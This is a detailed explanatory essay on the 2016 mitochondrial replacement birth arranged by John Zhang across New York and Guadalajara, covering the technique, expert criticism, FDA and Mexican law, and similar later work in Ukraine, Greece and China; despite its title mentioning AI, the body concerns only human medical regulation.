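# The 2016 mitochondrial replacement birth in Mexico as a precedent for avoiding national rules on AI

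## What did John Zhang's team do, and in which country?

On 6 April 2016 a Jordanian woman gave birth to a boy with DNA from his mother, his father and an egg donor. He was the first child born through spindle transfer, a form of mitochondrial replacement. Mitochondrial replacement gives an egg or embryo a donor's mitochondria in place of the mother's, so that she does not pass on a mitochondrial disease. The doctor in charge was John Zhang, founder of the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, which also has branches in Mexico.

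John Zhang's team did most of the procedure in the United States. They collected the eggs, swapped the chromosomes and fertilised the eggs in New York. Only the last step, placing the embryo in the mother's womb, took place in Guadalajara, Mexico. This makes the case a less clear example than it seems of regulatory arbitrage, which means arranging an activity across jurisdictions to avoid a stricter set of rules. Zhang is usually said to have taken the procedure to Mexico because American law stood in his way, but it is harder to say that he escaped American rules if he did most of the work in the United States.

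### Mitochondria and how to replace them

Mitochondria are the parts of a cell that produce its energy. They sit outside the nucleus and have their own DNA. This DNA contains 37 genes and makes up about 0.1% of a person's total DNA, as Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano explain in *Mitochondrial replacement techniques and Mexico's rule of law* (2017). Children get their mitochondria only from their mothers.

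Each cell has many mitochondria, and a harmful mutation can be present in all of them or only in some. The mutation load is the percentage of a person's or tissue's mitochondrial DNA that carries the mutation. The disease is generally worse when the load is higher. A woman with a mixture of normal and mutated mitochondrial DNA cannot predict what she will pass on, because the load in an egg can be very different from the load in the rest of her body.

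Leigh syndrome, the disease in this case, is a progressive, fatal disorder of the nervous system. Symptoms usually start in a baby's first year, and many patients die within two or three years, according to Fortune (2016). The expected threshold for illness is a load of about 60%, according to Medical Xpress' *Technique for 'three-parent baby' revealed* (2017), a press release from the publisher of Zhang's paper.

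A woman at risk can use a donor's egg and give up the genetic link to her child. She can also have doctors test her embryos and pick one with a low load, but that fails if all her eggs are badly affected. Spindle transfer is meant for women in that position. It goes like this:

1. Doctors stimulate the ovaries of the mother and of a healthy donor, and collect mature eggs from both.
2. In a mature egg the chromosomes sit together at one side, on a structure called the spindle. An embryologist holds the mother's egg still with one pipette and sucks out the spindle with another.
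3. The embryologist removes the donor's chromosomes from her egg and discards them, then places the mother's spindle just under the outer shell of the emptied egg.
4. An electric pulse or an inactivated virus makes the spindle and the donor egg fuse. Zhang's team used the pulse.
5. The embryologist injects the father's sperm. If the embryo grows into a blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that forms after several days, doctors can test it and transfer it to the womb.

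The child then has the parents' nuclear DNA and mostly the donor's mitochondria. Some of the mother's mitochondria tend to enter the donor's egg along with her chromosomes, an effect embryologists call carryover.

In pronuclear transfer, the embryologist first fertilises both women's eggs. Each fertilised egg has two pronuclei, the packets that hold the egg's and the sperm's chromosomes before they merge. The embryologist removes the pronuclei from the donor's fertilised egg and replaces them with the parents'. Unlike spindle transfer, this destroys an early embryo every time, which matters greatly to anyone who thinks human life deserves protection from fertilisation onward.

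### The case

The mother was 36 and had lost four pregnancies. Two of her children had died of Leigh syndrome, one at eight months and one at six years. These details come from Duke Health's *First Live Birth Validates Novel IVF Technique for Bypassing Inherited Mitochondrial Diseases*, a summary of a talk Zhang gave to American fertility specialists in October 2016. She carried the mutation 8993T>G, a one-letter change at position 8993 of the mitochondrial DNA. In her case, 24.5% of the copies of that DNA had the mutation, and she had no symptoms.

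However, genetic testing put the mutation load at nearly 100% in all five eggs the team collected from her. This is consistent with the affected children, whose loads had been above 95%. It also means that embryo selection would have had no embryos with a low load to choose from.

The team rebuilt all five eggs with donor cytoplasm (the contents of the cell outside the nucleus), and four grew into blastocysts. Three of the four had the wrong number of chromosomes, which left one normal embryo, a male with a mutation load of 5.7%. Its transfer led to an uneventful pregnancy and a birth at 37 weeks. In *Live Birth Derived From Oocyte Spindle Transfer To Prevent Mitochondrial Disease*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2017) reported loads of 2.36% to 9.23% across the boy's tested tissues and described him as healthy at seven months.

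The embryo was male, and men do not pass on their mitochondria, so the boy will not pass the donor's 37 mitochondrial genes to any children. Zhang's team presented the choice of a male embryo as a policy. Robin Lovell-Badge of the Francis Crick Institute in London doubted this in the Science Media Centre's *Expert reaction to study explaining technique behind first mitochondrial replacement therapy baby* (2017). He noted that the team had only one normal embryo and asked whether they would really have refused to transfer it if it had been female.

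Zhang had tried to replace mitochondria before. In 2003, in China, his team placed three embryos in a woman who had been unable to conceive, and all three miscarried, according to Scientific American's *"3-Parent Baby" Claim Raises Hopes—and Ethical Concerns* (2016).

### What other specialists thought of it

The paper appeared in the journal *Reproductive BioMedicine Online* in April 2017, next to an editorial that criticised it. Alikani and colleagues (2017), in *First birth following spindle transfer for mitochondrial replacement therapy*, wrote that the journal's editors had all wanted to publish the paper because other scientists needed the full details to judge the work. They published it despite what they called "weaknesses and limitations in a number of areas". Zhang's team had provided some more detail when the editors pressed for it, but the editors were still unsure about parts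 of the methods and results.

One technical objection was to the team's use of an electric pulse to fuse the cells. Lovell-Badge said that other researchers had abandoned electrofusion because it produced too many abnormal embryos, and three of Zhang's four were abnormal. The team chose a pulse because it leaves no viral DNA behind. Most groups fuse the cells with a virus, and nobody knows how much of its DNA remains. Four embryos are far too few to show whether the pulse caused the abnormalities, as Lovell-Badge more or less conceded when he asked if some other variable was responsible. His stronger criticism was that the team gave its settings without explaining how it had chosen them.

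The carryover of mitochondrial DNA drew sharper criticism from Dietrich Egli, who was developing the same technique at the New York Stem Cell Foundation. He told *Nature*, in a story reprinted by Scientific American, that the 5% carryover in the embryo was ten times what other groups had seen in embryos they never meant to implant. He said the technique "was not carried out well". *Current state of the art in the transmission of mitochondrial DNA* (2026), a review, cites a carryover of about 1% for spindle transfer, so his criticism has held up.

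The carryover seems unlikely to harm the boy. The highest load anyone measured was 9.23%, far below the 60% threshold. It is also below the more cautious level of 20%, under which doctors generally expect no symptoms, according to Jacques Cohen, an embryologist who advised Zhang's study on regulation. Three of the first eight British children born after mitochondrial replacement also had loads in this range, from 5% to 16%, Science Media Centre Spain noted in 2025.

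David Clancy of Lancaster University pointed out that doctors cannot ethically take needle biopsies from a healthy child's heart, brain or liver, so the organs where bad mitochondria would do most harm went unmeasured. The share of the mother's mitochondrial DNA in the boy's tissues may also change as he grows. The early figures are another reason for doubt. At the October 2016 meeting, Zhang gave an average share of 1.6%, but every figure in the range his team later published is higher.

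Only long-term follow-up could settle this, and there may be little of it. Zhang said in September 2016 that his group planned to monitor the child, and Peter Braude of King's College London praised the plan as a source of "essential" data on a first human case. The plan lost most of its value when the parents refused further monitoring unless the boy had a medical need for it. They had done so by the time the paper came out, according to BioNews' *Method behind first successful mitochondrial replacement therapy revealed* (2017).

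The mother's consent form did not list the specific risks of mitochondrial replacement, although the paper mentions "cautious counselling" of the parents. The egg donor's form did not mention that the team meant to use her eggs for this procedure, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *3-person IVF and exploiting a "no rules" global South*, which draws on the journal's editorial. The Center, an American advocacy group and a severe critic of Zhang, also faulted him for not seeking approval from an ethics board in the United States. He had gone to the Mexican clinic's own board, according to *Development of mitochondrial replacement therapy* (2020), a review of the field.

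Many specialists were still impressed. Braude called the case "an excellent proof of principle" for "a very deserving family", leaving aside the questions about consent and avoiding American regulation. Egli had said in 2016 that the work was badly done, but once he could read the paper he called it "a landmark study", as The Scientist's *Details of first three-parent IVF revealed* (2017) reported. Both of his judgments can be right, because the work was clumsy but also the first of its kind.

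Sian Harding, who had reviewed the ethics of the British procedure, said in September 2016 that Zhang's approach was as good as or better than what Britain would do. This was the warmest ethical endorsement, but it deserves less weight because she gave it about six months before the journal's editors described the consent forms in print.

### New York and Guadalajara

According to the April 2017 paper by Zhang's team, the ovarian stimulation and the work on the eggs took place at a private fertility clinic in New York. The team then froze the embryo and shipped it to an affiliated clinic in Guadalajara, whose staff warmed it and transferred it to the mother. Epstein Becker Green's *Response* (2017), an excerpt from a journal letter co-written by James Boiani, a lawyer at that firm, also places the egg donation, the embryo biopsy and the freezing in New York. The author list supports this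 account, since only two of the fourteen people named in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *Corrigendum to 'Live birth derived from oocyte spindle transfer'* (2017) have a Guadalajara address. They are Alejandro Chávez-Badiola, the Mexican clinic's medical director, and Zhang, who also lists his New York address.

*New Scientist* broke the story of the birth on 27 September 2016. According to the excerpt in Genetic Literacy Project's *World's first baby born from new, controversial three parent embryo technique* (2016), the United States had not approved the method, so Zhang went to Mexico, where, he said, "there are no rules". He added, "To save lives is the ethical thing to do."

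Smithsonian Magazine's *Welcome the First "Three-Parent" Baby Into the World* (2016) reported that American doctors had performed a mitochondrial donation in Mexico. The *Nature* story in Scientific American has a section on why Zhang chose Mexico. Geoffrey Hawes, a spokesman for New Hope, said the clinic already had a branch there, but refused to discuss whether regulation had played a part. Reporters disagreed about where the mother gave birth. The KFF Health News round-up, *First Baby Born Using New Wave Of 'Three-Parent' IVF Technique* (2016), includes a *New York Times* report that the boy was born in New York and a report from the health news site *STAT* that he was born in Mexico.

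The October 2016 meeting, where Zhang presented his data to other specialists, did not clear this up. Duke Health's summary of the talk placed the procedure in Guadalajara. A conference report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society (2016) did the same and said the purpose was to bypass an American ban. In that report, Chávez-Badiola says that "everything in Mexico was done within the regulatory frame" for such treatments. This is consistent with what is now known, since it covers only what happened in Mexico. Neither Duke Health nor Scientific American quotes Zhang as saying that the egg work took place in Mexico, so it is unclear whether his team misled people or left a mistake uncorrected.

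In the first detailed legal analysis of the case, published on 23 March 2017, Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano wrongly assumed that the spindle transfer had happened in Guadalajara. Zhang's paper came out less than two weeks later. In October they added a notice to their article with the new information and explained that they had relied on what was available at the time.

By June 2017 Zhang was open about the arrangement, comparing his technique to an iPhone "designed in California and assembled in China". Chan, Palacios-González and Medina Arellano quote the comparison in *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques, Scientific Tourism, and the Global Politics of Science* (2017) and take it as a sign that he had no plans to build up Mexican science, because the skilled work would stay in the United States.

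Despite this correction, the 2026 review that gives the 1% carryover figure still lists Mexico among the countries where a lack of rules, or a permissive law, made births by spindle transfer possible. It does not mention New York.

Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano think Zhang's remark about rules most likely meant that Mexico had no law specifically about mitochondrial replacement, which was true. Chan and colleagues complain that most commentators took him literally, although Mexico does regulate medical research and his team may have broken those regulations. Either way, the remark can apply only to what he did in Mexico, where he thawed and transferred an embryo that his team had already made in New York.

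## Which laws applied, and how did regulators respond?

The mother gave birth on 6 April 2016, at 37 weeks. Doctors count a pregnancy from about two weeks before conception, so the embryo transfer in Guadalajara must have taken place around the second week of August 2015. BuzzFeed News also dates the procedure to the summer of 2015. The team did the egg work in New York earlier, because they had to freeze the embryo and ship it before the transfer.

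The United States ban on mitochondrial replacement cannot have been Zhang's reason for going to Mexico unless he saw it coming, although it is the usual explanation. The ban is a clause that Congress first put into a spending law in December 2015, about four months after the transfer. Even legal scholars have missed this timing. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano list the clause among the things that seem to have prompted Zhang to go to Mexico, and *Mexico and Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques*, a later review of the case, cites it to explain why a foreign clinic was convenient for him.

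### American law before and after December 2015

An older rule already applied in August 2015. In the late 1990s, some American clinics treated infertile women by injecting cytoplasm from a donor's egg into the patient's egg. This procedure, called cytoplasmic transfer, also carries over some of the donor's mitochondria. Around 2001, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took the position that such work needs an investigational new drug application (IND). An IND must be in effect before anyone may test an unlicensed drug or biological product in people in the United States.

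Zhang could not lawfully treat a patient in New York without an IND, but in the summer of 2015 he could still have applied for one. The process would have been slow, and the FDA might well have refused. The agency's later account of its dealings with him mentions no request before 22 April 2016, sixteen days after the birth. By then the FDA could no longer accept an application.

The reason was the December 2015 appropriations rider, a clause in the yearly law that funds the FDA. It bars the agency from spending money to acknowledge an IND for research that deliberately gives a human embryo "a heritable genetic modification", meaning a genetic change it could pass on. It also treats any such application as never received. Without this second provision, applications might have gone through by default, because an IND normally takes effect 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency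 objects.

The rider effectively bans mitochondrial replacement without making it a crime. Johnson and Bowman (2022) explain in *Inherited regulation for advanced ARTs* that the ban depends on older law, which forbids clinics to use an unlicensed product on patients without FDA authorisation. The rider prevents the FDA from considering whether to give that authorisation.

The rider arguably does not cover male embryos. Men do not pass on their mitochondria, so replacing those in a male embryo is arguably not a "heritable" change. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano make this argument, and it fits the advice of an American expert panel, which concluded in February 2016 that first trials would be ethical if doctors transferred only male embryos. The FDA has not accepted the argument. A spokesperson said that research on modifying embryos to prevent mitochondrial disease could not take place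 in the United States that fiscal year, with no exception for males. Two American law and ethics scholars, Eli Adashi and Glenn Cohen, have argued that Congress was aiming at changes to nuclear DNA and should revise the rider to allow mitochondrial replacement.

Congress has not done so. The rider is part of a yearly law, so it lapses unless Congress renews it. U.S. Congress' *H. R. 5371*, the spending act for fiscal 2026, repeats the 2015 wording as section 734. That fiscal year ended on 30 September 2026. At the start of September, the president signed a stopgap law (Williams, 2026, *Trump signs bill funding the government through December*) that keeps agencies open through 11 December (Roll Call, 2026, *Funding extension clears House, avoiding shutdown threat*). Stopgap laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions, so the rider should still be in force in early December 2026.

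It will probably continue after that. On 4 June, the House passed its fiscal 2027 bill for the FDA with the same clause (Newberger, Koblitz and colleagues, 2026, *Riders on the Storm Part 1*). The Senate is further behind, and its Appropriations Committee released its final five bills for the year only on 16 November (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026).

### The FDA's letter of August 2017

The FDA (2017) wrote to Zhang on 4 August 2017, four months after his paper came out. It addressed him as head of both New Hope and Darwin Life, a company he had set up to sell the technique, and it took the facts of the case from his own paper. Its reasoning went like this:

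1. The embryo was a product made of human cells. The FDA regulates many such products fairly lightly, but only if nobody has done more than "minimal manipulation" to the cells. Zhang's team had gone beyond that, so the embryo also counted as a drug and a biological product.
2. Anyone who markets a biological product needs a licence, which the FDA grants on evidence that the product is safe, pure and potent. Until then, the developer may give it to patients only with an IND in effect. Zhang had neither.
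3. He could not get an IND either, because of the rider. The FDA had turned down his April 2016 request for a preliminary meeting on the same ground.
4. A company may export an unlicensed product only if an exemption applies, and none applied to this embryo.

The FDA had authority over the case, even though the patient received her treatment abroad, because it classed the modified embryo as a drug. Johnson and Bowman read the FDA's letter as confirming that the agency regulates the embryo itself, wherever the transfer takes place.

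The third step leaves a developer with no way to get permission. Leigh Turner, a bioethicist at the University of Minnesota, pointed out in The Niche's *FDA chides US doc who genetically modified human embryo* that the FDA was telling Zhang he needed an investigational new drug application (IND) while being unable to consider one.

The export analysis is the most specific part of the letter. One exemption requires an IND in effect, another requires the exporter to send the FDA a written certification, and a third requires a written notification. Zhang had sent neither the certification nor the notification. Some exports to countries described in the statute need no notification, but Mexico is not one of those countries. The FDA gave the two missing documents only as examples, so it is unclear whether Zhang could have shipped the embryo lawfully by filing the right paperwork. Sending the embryo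 to Mexico left it within the FDA's reach and added a violation, because there would have been no embryo to export if the team had done the egg work in Guadalajara.

The FDA also objected to Zhang's advertising. The companies' websites called mitochondrial replacement "the first proven treatment for certain genetic disorders", "a cure for Mitochondrial Disease" and a "successful solution to age-related infertility", and promoted it as a way of "prolonging natural fertility". Nobody may market a biological product without a licence, however good the evidence, and here the evidence was thin. Zhang's paper described one child, whose mother had sought treatment because of a mitochondrial disease, and his 2003 attempt to help an infertile woman had not led to a live birth.

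### What Zhang had promised

In April 2016 Zhang promised the FDA that Darwin Life would not use spindle transfer "again within the United States to support ex-US studies or procedures" until an investigational new drug application was in effect and the FDA had authorised a trial. The agency later quoted this promise back to him.

The word "again" suggests that Zhang had already told the FDA about the work in New York. If so, the agency knew the location of the spindle transfer five months before *New Scientist* announced the birth and almost a year before other specialists found out. This makes it harder to argue that Zhang was hiding the New York work from American regulators, although it doesn't excuse the public confusion his clinics allowed to spread.

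The undertaking also makes Zhang's later remarks look worse. In June 2017, fourteen months after promising to stop dividing the work between two countries, he compared that arrangement to the iPhone, which is designed in one country and assembled in another. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano (2017), in *Author's response to peer commentaries*, cite the magazine article in which Zhang discussed his plans that month, and they took him to mean that he would continue to divide the work between the two countries.

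The FDA objected that Zhang kept marketing the procedure "despite that commitment", but it did not accuse him of performing it again. A commentary in BioNews said that Zhang had agreed not to market the technique, but the sentence the FDA quoted covers only its use. He could therefore have kept the literal terms of his commitment while advertising a service he could not lawfully provide from New York.

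### Did any penalty follow?

No one has reported any FDA sanctions against Zhang. The FDA lists its letter to him as an "untitled letter", the milder of its two standard notices. The agency sends a warning letter for serious violations and tells the recipient that it may take enforcement action if they are not corrected. It sends an untitled letter for less serious violations, without that threat. At the end of the letter, the FDA asked Zhang to write back explaining how he would fix the violation and prevent another. Johnson and Bowman found that the FDA had set no sanctions and taken no further action by the time they wrote, in 2022. The agency's list, which runs to the end of 2023, includes no second letter to Darwin Life.

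Observers at the time thought the letter was tougher than this. Turner told BuzzFeed News that it was "like a shot across the bow", and Paul Knoepfler, a cell biologist at the University of California, Davis, thought that the FDA seemed "pretty serious". The Center for Genetics and Society's *Researchers Condemn Fertility Doctor's Rogue Science* overstated the letter by saying that the agency had ordered Zhang to stop exporting embryos. On the same day, however, the FDA published a general notice that clinical research on mitochondrial replacement "cannot legally proceed in the United States". *FDA: US Clinical Research Using Three-Parent Baby Technique is Illegal* (Brennan, 2017) reported the notice and said that New Hope had not responded to a request for comment. The notice may have mattered more than the letter, because it made the legal position clear to every other American clinic.

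Specialists had already begun to argue about whether Zhang broke the law. Norbert Gleicher and three colleagues wrote to the journal that had published his paper, saying that the division of work between New York and Mexico "clearly established intent to breach FDA guidelines". They also criticised the journal's editors for praising Zhang. James Boiani, a Washington lawyer, co-wrote a reply saying that Gleicher's group seemed to be misinformed about the FDA's guidelines. His firm, Epstein Becker Green, dates the reply to 13 July 2017 and does not say in its notice whether Boiani had any connection to Zhang.

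The FDA's letter came three weeks later and mostly supported Gleicher's position, since the agency found that Zhang had broken the law. Boiani may still have been right about the wording, because the FDA relied on statutes and binding regulations rather than guidelines and made no finding about Zhang's intent.

### Mexico's research regulations

Mexico had no law specifically about mitochondrial replacement, but its regulations on health research apply to fertility research. Article 56 allows research on assisted fertilisation only if it is meant to solve sterility problems that cannot be solved another way.

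In their March 2017 article, Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano argued that Zhang's team had broken this rule. Mitochondrial replacement was still experimental, so it counted as research, and the regulations define assisted fertilisation broadly enough to include it. But the mother was not sterile, since she could become pregnant and had given birth to two children, who inherited a fatal disease from her. The possible penalties included a warning, closure of the clinic, up to 36 hours in jail, or a fine of up to about $62,000.

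The weak point in this argument is the word "sterility", which the regulations do not define. In a commentary on the article, Tetsuya Ishii thought that researchers could defend a broader meaning that includes difficulty having a child, and this woman had lost four pregnancies. Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano replied with three divorce cases from the 1960s in which Mexican federal courts defined a sterile woman as one who cannot conceive. The cases support their reading but are not binding, and both authors accepted that only a new law or ruling could settle the question.

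In the same reply, published in October 2017, they withdrew the accusation. They now knew that the spindle transfer had taken place in New York, not Mexico, so they concluded that Zhang's team "did not violate" Article 56. This was fair to Zhang, but they may have conceded too much. Placing the experimental embryo in the woman's womb was arguably part of the experiment, and that happened in Guadalajara. In March, they had considered the spindle transfer and the pregnancy together when they asked whether the work was research on human beings. They did not explain why the same approach would fail for Article 56.

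They stood by their general reading of the law. Under that reading, Article 56 oddly lets a Mexican clinic try mitochondrial replacement on an infertile woman if nothing else would help her, but not on a fertile woman who wants to avoid passing on a disease. The reading still matters because the ethics board of Zhang's Mexican clinic had approved a general protocol that included spindle transfer, so the team had its own board's permission to do the whole procedure there.

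López, Betancourt and colleagues repeated the withdrawn accusation four years later in *The need for regulation in the practice of human assisted reproduction* (2021), and wrote that the technique was carried out in Mexico.

The Mexican authorities seem to have done very little. *Mexico and Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques* reports how several of them replied to freedom of information requests. The national bioethics council, the federal health ministry and the health authorities of Jalisco, the state that includes Guadalajara, all said that nobody had consulted them or that they had not known about the procedure. The federal commission on health risks said it had been consulted about whether the case was legal, but would not disclose its answer. The review describes this as puzzling, because the commission certifies the premises of fertility clinics and has no authority to give legal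 advice on their procedures. Mexican law did not require Zhang to consult any of these bodies.

### The Mexican bill

The publicity affected Mexican politics more than Mexican regulators. On 21 September 2016, six days before the news of the birth, the health committee of the lower house of Congress approved a bill to restrict assisted reproduction. According to Palacios-González and Medina-Arellano, the proposals would have banned the creation of genetically modified embryos, all experiments on embryos, and the transport of eggs, sperm or embryos out of the country. They would also have stopped single people and same-sex couples from using surrogates.

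Zhang's announcement gave the bill's supporters a new argument, but it did not cause the bill. Conservative politicians admitted the text was imperfect but said passing it was better than leaving Mexico open to more experiments like his. The deputy who had proposed the bill said her side would seek to prohibit pronuclear transfer, although Zhang had used a different technique.

The bill might not have stopped him. It would have banned creating modified embryos in Mexico, but this embryo was created in New York. Its ban on taking embryos out of the country would not have applied to bringing one in. The ban on experiments might have covered the transfer, depending on how a court read it.

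The full chamber never voted on the bill. Academics, scientists and human rights activists campaigned successfully to stop it, and *Mexico and Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques* later described it as "frozen", meaning that deputies could revive it at any time. The publicity made a restrictive law more likely for a while, but when López and colleagues searched Mexican law in 2021, they still found no legislation specifically on assisted reproduction.

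### The United Kingdom's licensing system

Of the three countries, only Britain had written rules for mitochondrial replacement before the boy was born. Both houses of Parliament had voted for them by February 2015, and they came into force on 29 October 2015. A clinic must get two permissions from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, the British fertility regulator. One committee decides whether to amend the clinic's licence so that it can offer the treatment, and another then decides whether to approve treatment for each patient.

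The British rules allow only spindle transfer and pronuclear transfer, and only to prevent serious mitochondrial disease. Infertility is not an acceptable reason, which makes British law nearly the reverse of Mexico's Article 56. Clinics may transfer both male and female embryos, although the American panel had advised against transferring female ones. The regulator encourages clinics to follow up the children but cannot make parents take part, so a British family could refuse further tests, as the Jordanian couple did.

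In December 2016 the British regulator decided that clinics could begin treatment, cautiously and case by case. It announced the first licence, for Newcastle, on 16 March 2017, and two women received approval for treatment there in February 2018. Newcastle's licence covers only pronuclear transfer, so the first British patients did not have the procedure that Zhang had used.

In *First birth following spindle transfer for mitochondrial replacement therapy*, the editors of the journal that published Zhang's paper called the birth "a steppingstone" and said it had played a role in encouraging the British regulator's December decision. The publisher made the same claim in a press release carried by Medical Xpress.

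The birth may have influenced the British regulator, since a healthy baby is reassuring to a regulator about to approve a new treatment. But the editors and publisher of Zhang's paper had an interest in its importance, and the timing suggests that any influence was small. British researchers had worked on the technique since the 2000s, and Parliament had voted for it about six months before the embryo transfer in Guadalajara. The regulator made its decision almost four months before Zhang's full paper came out. Unless it had seen unpublished data, it knew of the case only from a conference abstract, a talk and what Zhang's team had told the press.

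## Was it regulatory arbitrage, and did others follow the same route?

Writers have described Zhang's case in three ways. On the first account, he broke no law because he moved every step of the treatment to a country where it was legal. If his own government objected, it would have to persuade Mexico to change its rules. On the second, he broke the law at home and finished the work abroad, which is a simpler problem because his own government could punish him if it wanted to. Chan and colleagues give a third account, which looks at the harm to Mexico.

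### Lawful arbitrage or evasion

In lawful arbitrage, every step is legal in the place where it happens. Gizmodo's *The FDA Is Cracking Down on the Doctor Marketing 3-Parent Babies* (2017) came close to describing the birth this way, calling it "a tricky legal work-around". It explained that Zhang made the embryo in New York because Mexican rules made it difficult to do so in Mexico, and transferred it in Guadalajara because American law forbade the transfer in the United States.

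Regulatory arbitrage fails as an explanation on the American side because the FDA objected to what Zhang did in New York. It is also doubtful on the Mexican side, since the Guadalajara clinic's ethics board had approved a protocol that included spindle transfer.

Zhang would have come closer to lawful arbitrage by doing everything in Guadalajara, but he would then have lost his best defence under Mexico's Article 56, that the spindle transfer had happened elsewhere. The procedure was not clearly legal in either country for a fertile woman with a mitochondrial mutation.

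Leigh Turner, the bioethicist who had pointed out the catch in the FDA's letter, told Gizmodo in August 2017 that Darwin Life could keep performing the technique only by committing "regulatory arbitrage" and moving the whole company to another country. He was describing a step Zhang had not yet taken, not classifying the 2016 birth. His usage is still more exact than applying the term to that birth, because a company that leaves the US entirely is beyond the reach of its rules, while a clinic with a laboratory in Manhattan is not.

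Evasion, meaning a step that is illegal at home and goes unpunished, fits the case better. The FDA found that Zhang had broken the law, and no one has reported a penalty. The word still needs some care, because no court has tested the FDA's finding. "Evasion" also suggests secrecy, but Zhang seems to have told the FDA about the New York work within weeks of the birth, as if he thought forgiveness would be easier to get than permission.

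### Scientific tourism

In medical tourism, patients travel abroad for treatment. Chan and colleagues use "scientific tourism" for cases where researchers cross a border to carry out experimental procedures, and they argue that this can harm the host country.

Chan and colleagues expected several harms to Mexico. Embryo research was already politically fragile there, and since 2007 several states had amended their constitutions to protect life from conception or fertilisation. A foreign doctor's stunt gave conservatives a reason to demand tighter laws. Mexican scientists would then have to work under those laws, and most could not afford to take their research abroad. Foreign researchers also take up the time of overstretched regulators. Chan and colleagues compare this to the brain drain and to biopiracy, the taking of a poor country's biological resources.

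They argue that legislators sometimes leave a gap in the law on purpose, because it is the only compromise both sides will accept or because they are still negotiating. An outsider who treats the gap as permission can wreck the negotiation.

This description is about who is harmed, so it is compatible with calling the case evasion. It seems to fit only partly. Zhang's embryo did much of the travelling, and a Mexican doctor was medical director of the clinic that received it. The restrictive bill stalled, so the worst harm that Chan and colleagues feared has not happened. The burden on Mexican regulators also looks light, since most of them said nobody had consulted them. The damage to Mexico's reputation and the lack of any benefit to Mexican science are easier to see.

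Glenn Cohen, one of the two scholars who asked Congress to revise the rider, thought the case showed the limits of one country's rules. Chan and colleagues worry about a related interpretation, in which people blame the host country's weak laws and overlook the scientist. They contrast Zhang's case with that of Paolo Macchiarini, a surgeon whose tissue-engineered transplants became a scandal in Sweden. Press coverage of Macchiarini focused on his character and the people who had helped him, and hardly anyone concluded that Sweden was a lawless place to do science.

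The facts of 2016 support Chan and colleagues more than Cohen, because American rules applied to the steps that mattered and Zhang chose to take those steps anyway. Cohen's point is true in general, but Ukraine is a better example of it than Mexico.

### Did the birth set a precedent?

Zhang's case set no legal precedent in his favour, because no court or regulator approved what he did. The one formal finding, the FDA's letter, went against him.

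People also call something a precedent when it shows others what they can do and what consequences they will face. The birth could well have been a precedent of this kind, because it produced a healthy baby, worldwide publicity and no reported penalty. Checking this requires finding out who did something similar afterwards and whether they had already started before the birth.

### China

Zhang had helped take this work abroad before the 2016 birth. American work on pronuclear transfer had stalled once the FDA began to require an IND for it, and the failed pregnancy that his team reported in 2003 came from using the method in Guangzhou, China. China's health ministry banned the use of nuclear transfer to treat infertility that same year, whereas Mexico never introduced a similar ban.

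Another Chinese case was reported just after the Mexican one. On 19 October 2016, 22 days after news of Zhang's patient became public, Reardon (2016) wrote in *Reports of 'three-parent babies' multiply* that a paper under review at an unnamed journal claimed a birth in China. If the claim was right, the Chinese team must have treated its patient many months before the Mexican birth was reported.

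### Ukraine

The timing in Ukraine is almost as clear. Researchers there announced on 13 October 2016 that two women were pregnant, according to Reardon. That was 16 days after *New Scientist* broke the story of Zhang's patient. A critic quoted at the time by BioEdge, a bioethics news site, called the situation "a race to the bottom". It may have been one, but the Ukrainian doctors must have begun before the story appeared, because stimulating a woman's ovaries takes about ten days and a pregnancy test has to wait about two weeks after the eggs are collected.

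The Nadiya Clinic in Kyiv, run by Valery Zukin, also used the technique for a different purpose, which was to help women who had failed to conceive. Most of them had no mitochondrial disease to pass on. By mid-2018, four children had been born through the clinic's treatment, and three more women were pregnant.

Zhang influenced what happened next in Kyiv through his business. WHYY's *Clinic claims success in making babies with 3 parents' DNA* reported that Zukin had helped form a company with a New York clinic, called Darwin Life-Nadiya, to market the service to American women willing to travel to Ukraine. Foreigners paid about $15,000 and Ukrainians about $8,000, whereas Zhang had told Gizmodo in 2017 that his own version could cost up to $100,000.

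This is close to what Turner had said Darwin Life would have to do. If doctors collect the eggs, rebuild them and transfer the embryos in Kyiv, the FDA has no American embryo to regulate and no export to object to. The arrangement also complies with the literal terms of Zhang's promise to the agency. The Ukrainian venture, unlike the Mexican birth, could arguably be called lawful arbitrage.

In October 2019, doctors from the Ukrainian clinic reported that the treatment had no benefit for women aged 37 and over. The Center for Genetics and Society reposted an article on the findings, *Controversial '3-Parent Baby' Fertility Technique Fails to Deliver for Older Women*.

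### Greece

The Greek work was a registered pilot study, so it is more informative than the Ukrainian treatments. Embryotools, a Barcelona company, worked with doctors in Athens and used spindle transfer, as Zhang had. The first baby, a boy, was born there in April 2019 to a 32-year-old woman (Assuncao, 2019, *Two moms and a dad give birth to healthy 'three-person baby'*).

When the team first published its full results in 2023, it had treated 25 women in 28 cycles, which led to 19 embryo transfers and six children. Liu Xia (刘霞, 2026) reports in *线粒体替代疗法安全性引发争议*, an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, that three of the six women under 36 had a child, compared with three of the 19 women aged 36 to 39. There was no control group, and the researchers said the numbers were too small to show whether the technique works.

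The Greek study doesn't look like a copy of what Zhang did. The team was treating a different condition, worked within a trial, and published its findings, including those unfavorable to the technique. The dates would still allow Zhang's case to have led to the study, and the birth of a healthy baby must have made it easier to recruit patients.

### The infertility market

By 2019 at least ten babies had been born to apparently infertile women after mitochondrial replacement, according to a news report reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. The European Society of Human Reproduction and Embryology, the main professional body in the field, urged "extreme caution" about using the technique to treat infertility, but clinics continued to sell it.

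*Nature* reported in July 2026 that a small number of clinics were offering mitochondrial replacement to improve the chances of having a baby. Liu Xia, summarising the investigation, places the clinics in Asia, Europe and the Americas. BioTexCom, a clinic in Kyiv, advertises packages from $7,400. The head of a fertility group in the Philippines claims that young mitochondria can make a 40-year-old's eggs like those of a 25-year-old.

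Later in 2026, the health news site *STAT* published a long investigation of the trade. According to a 25 November summary by the Center for Genetics and Society, the investigation found that clinics in countries without regulation now routinely offer three-person IVF, the popular name for mitochondrial replacement, to patients who travel for it. "Routinely" sounds like more than *Nature*'s "small number", but both can be true if a few clinics treat many foreigners.

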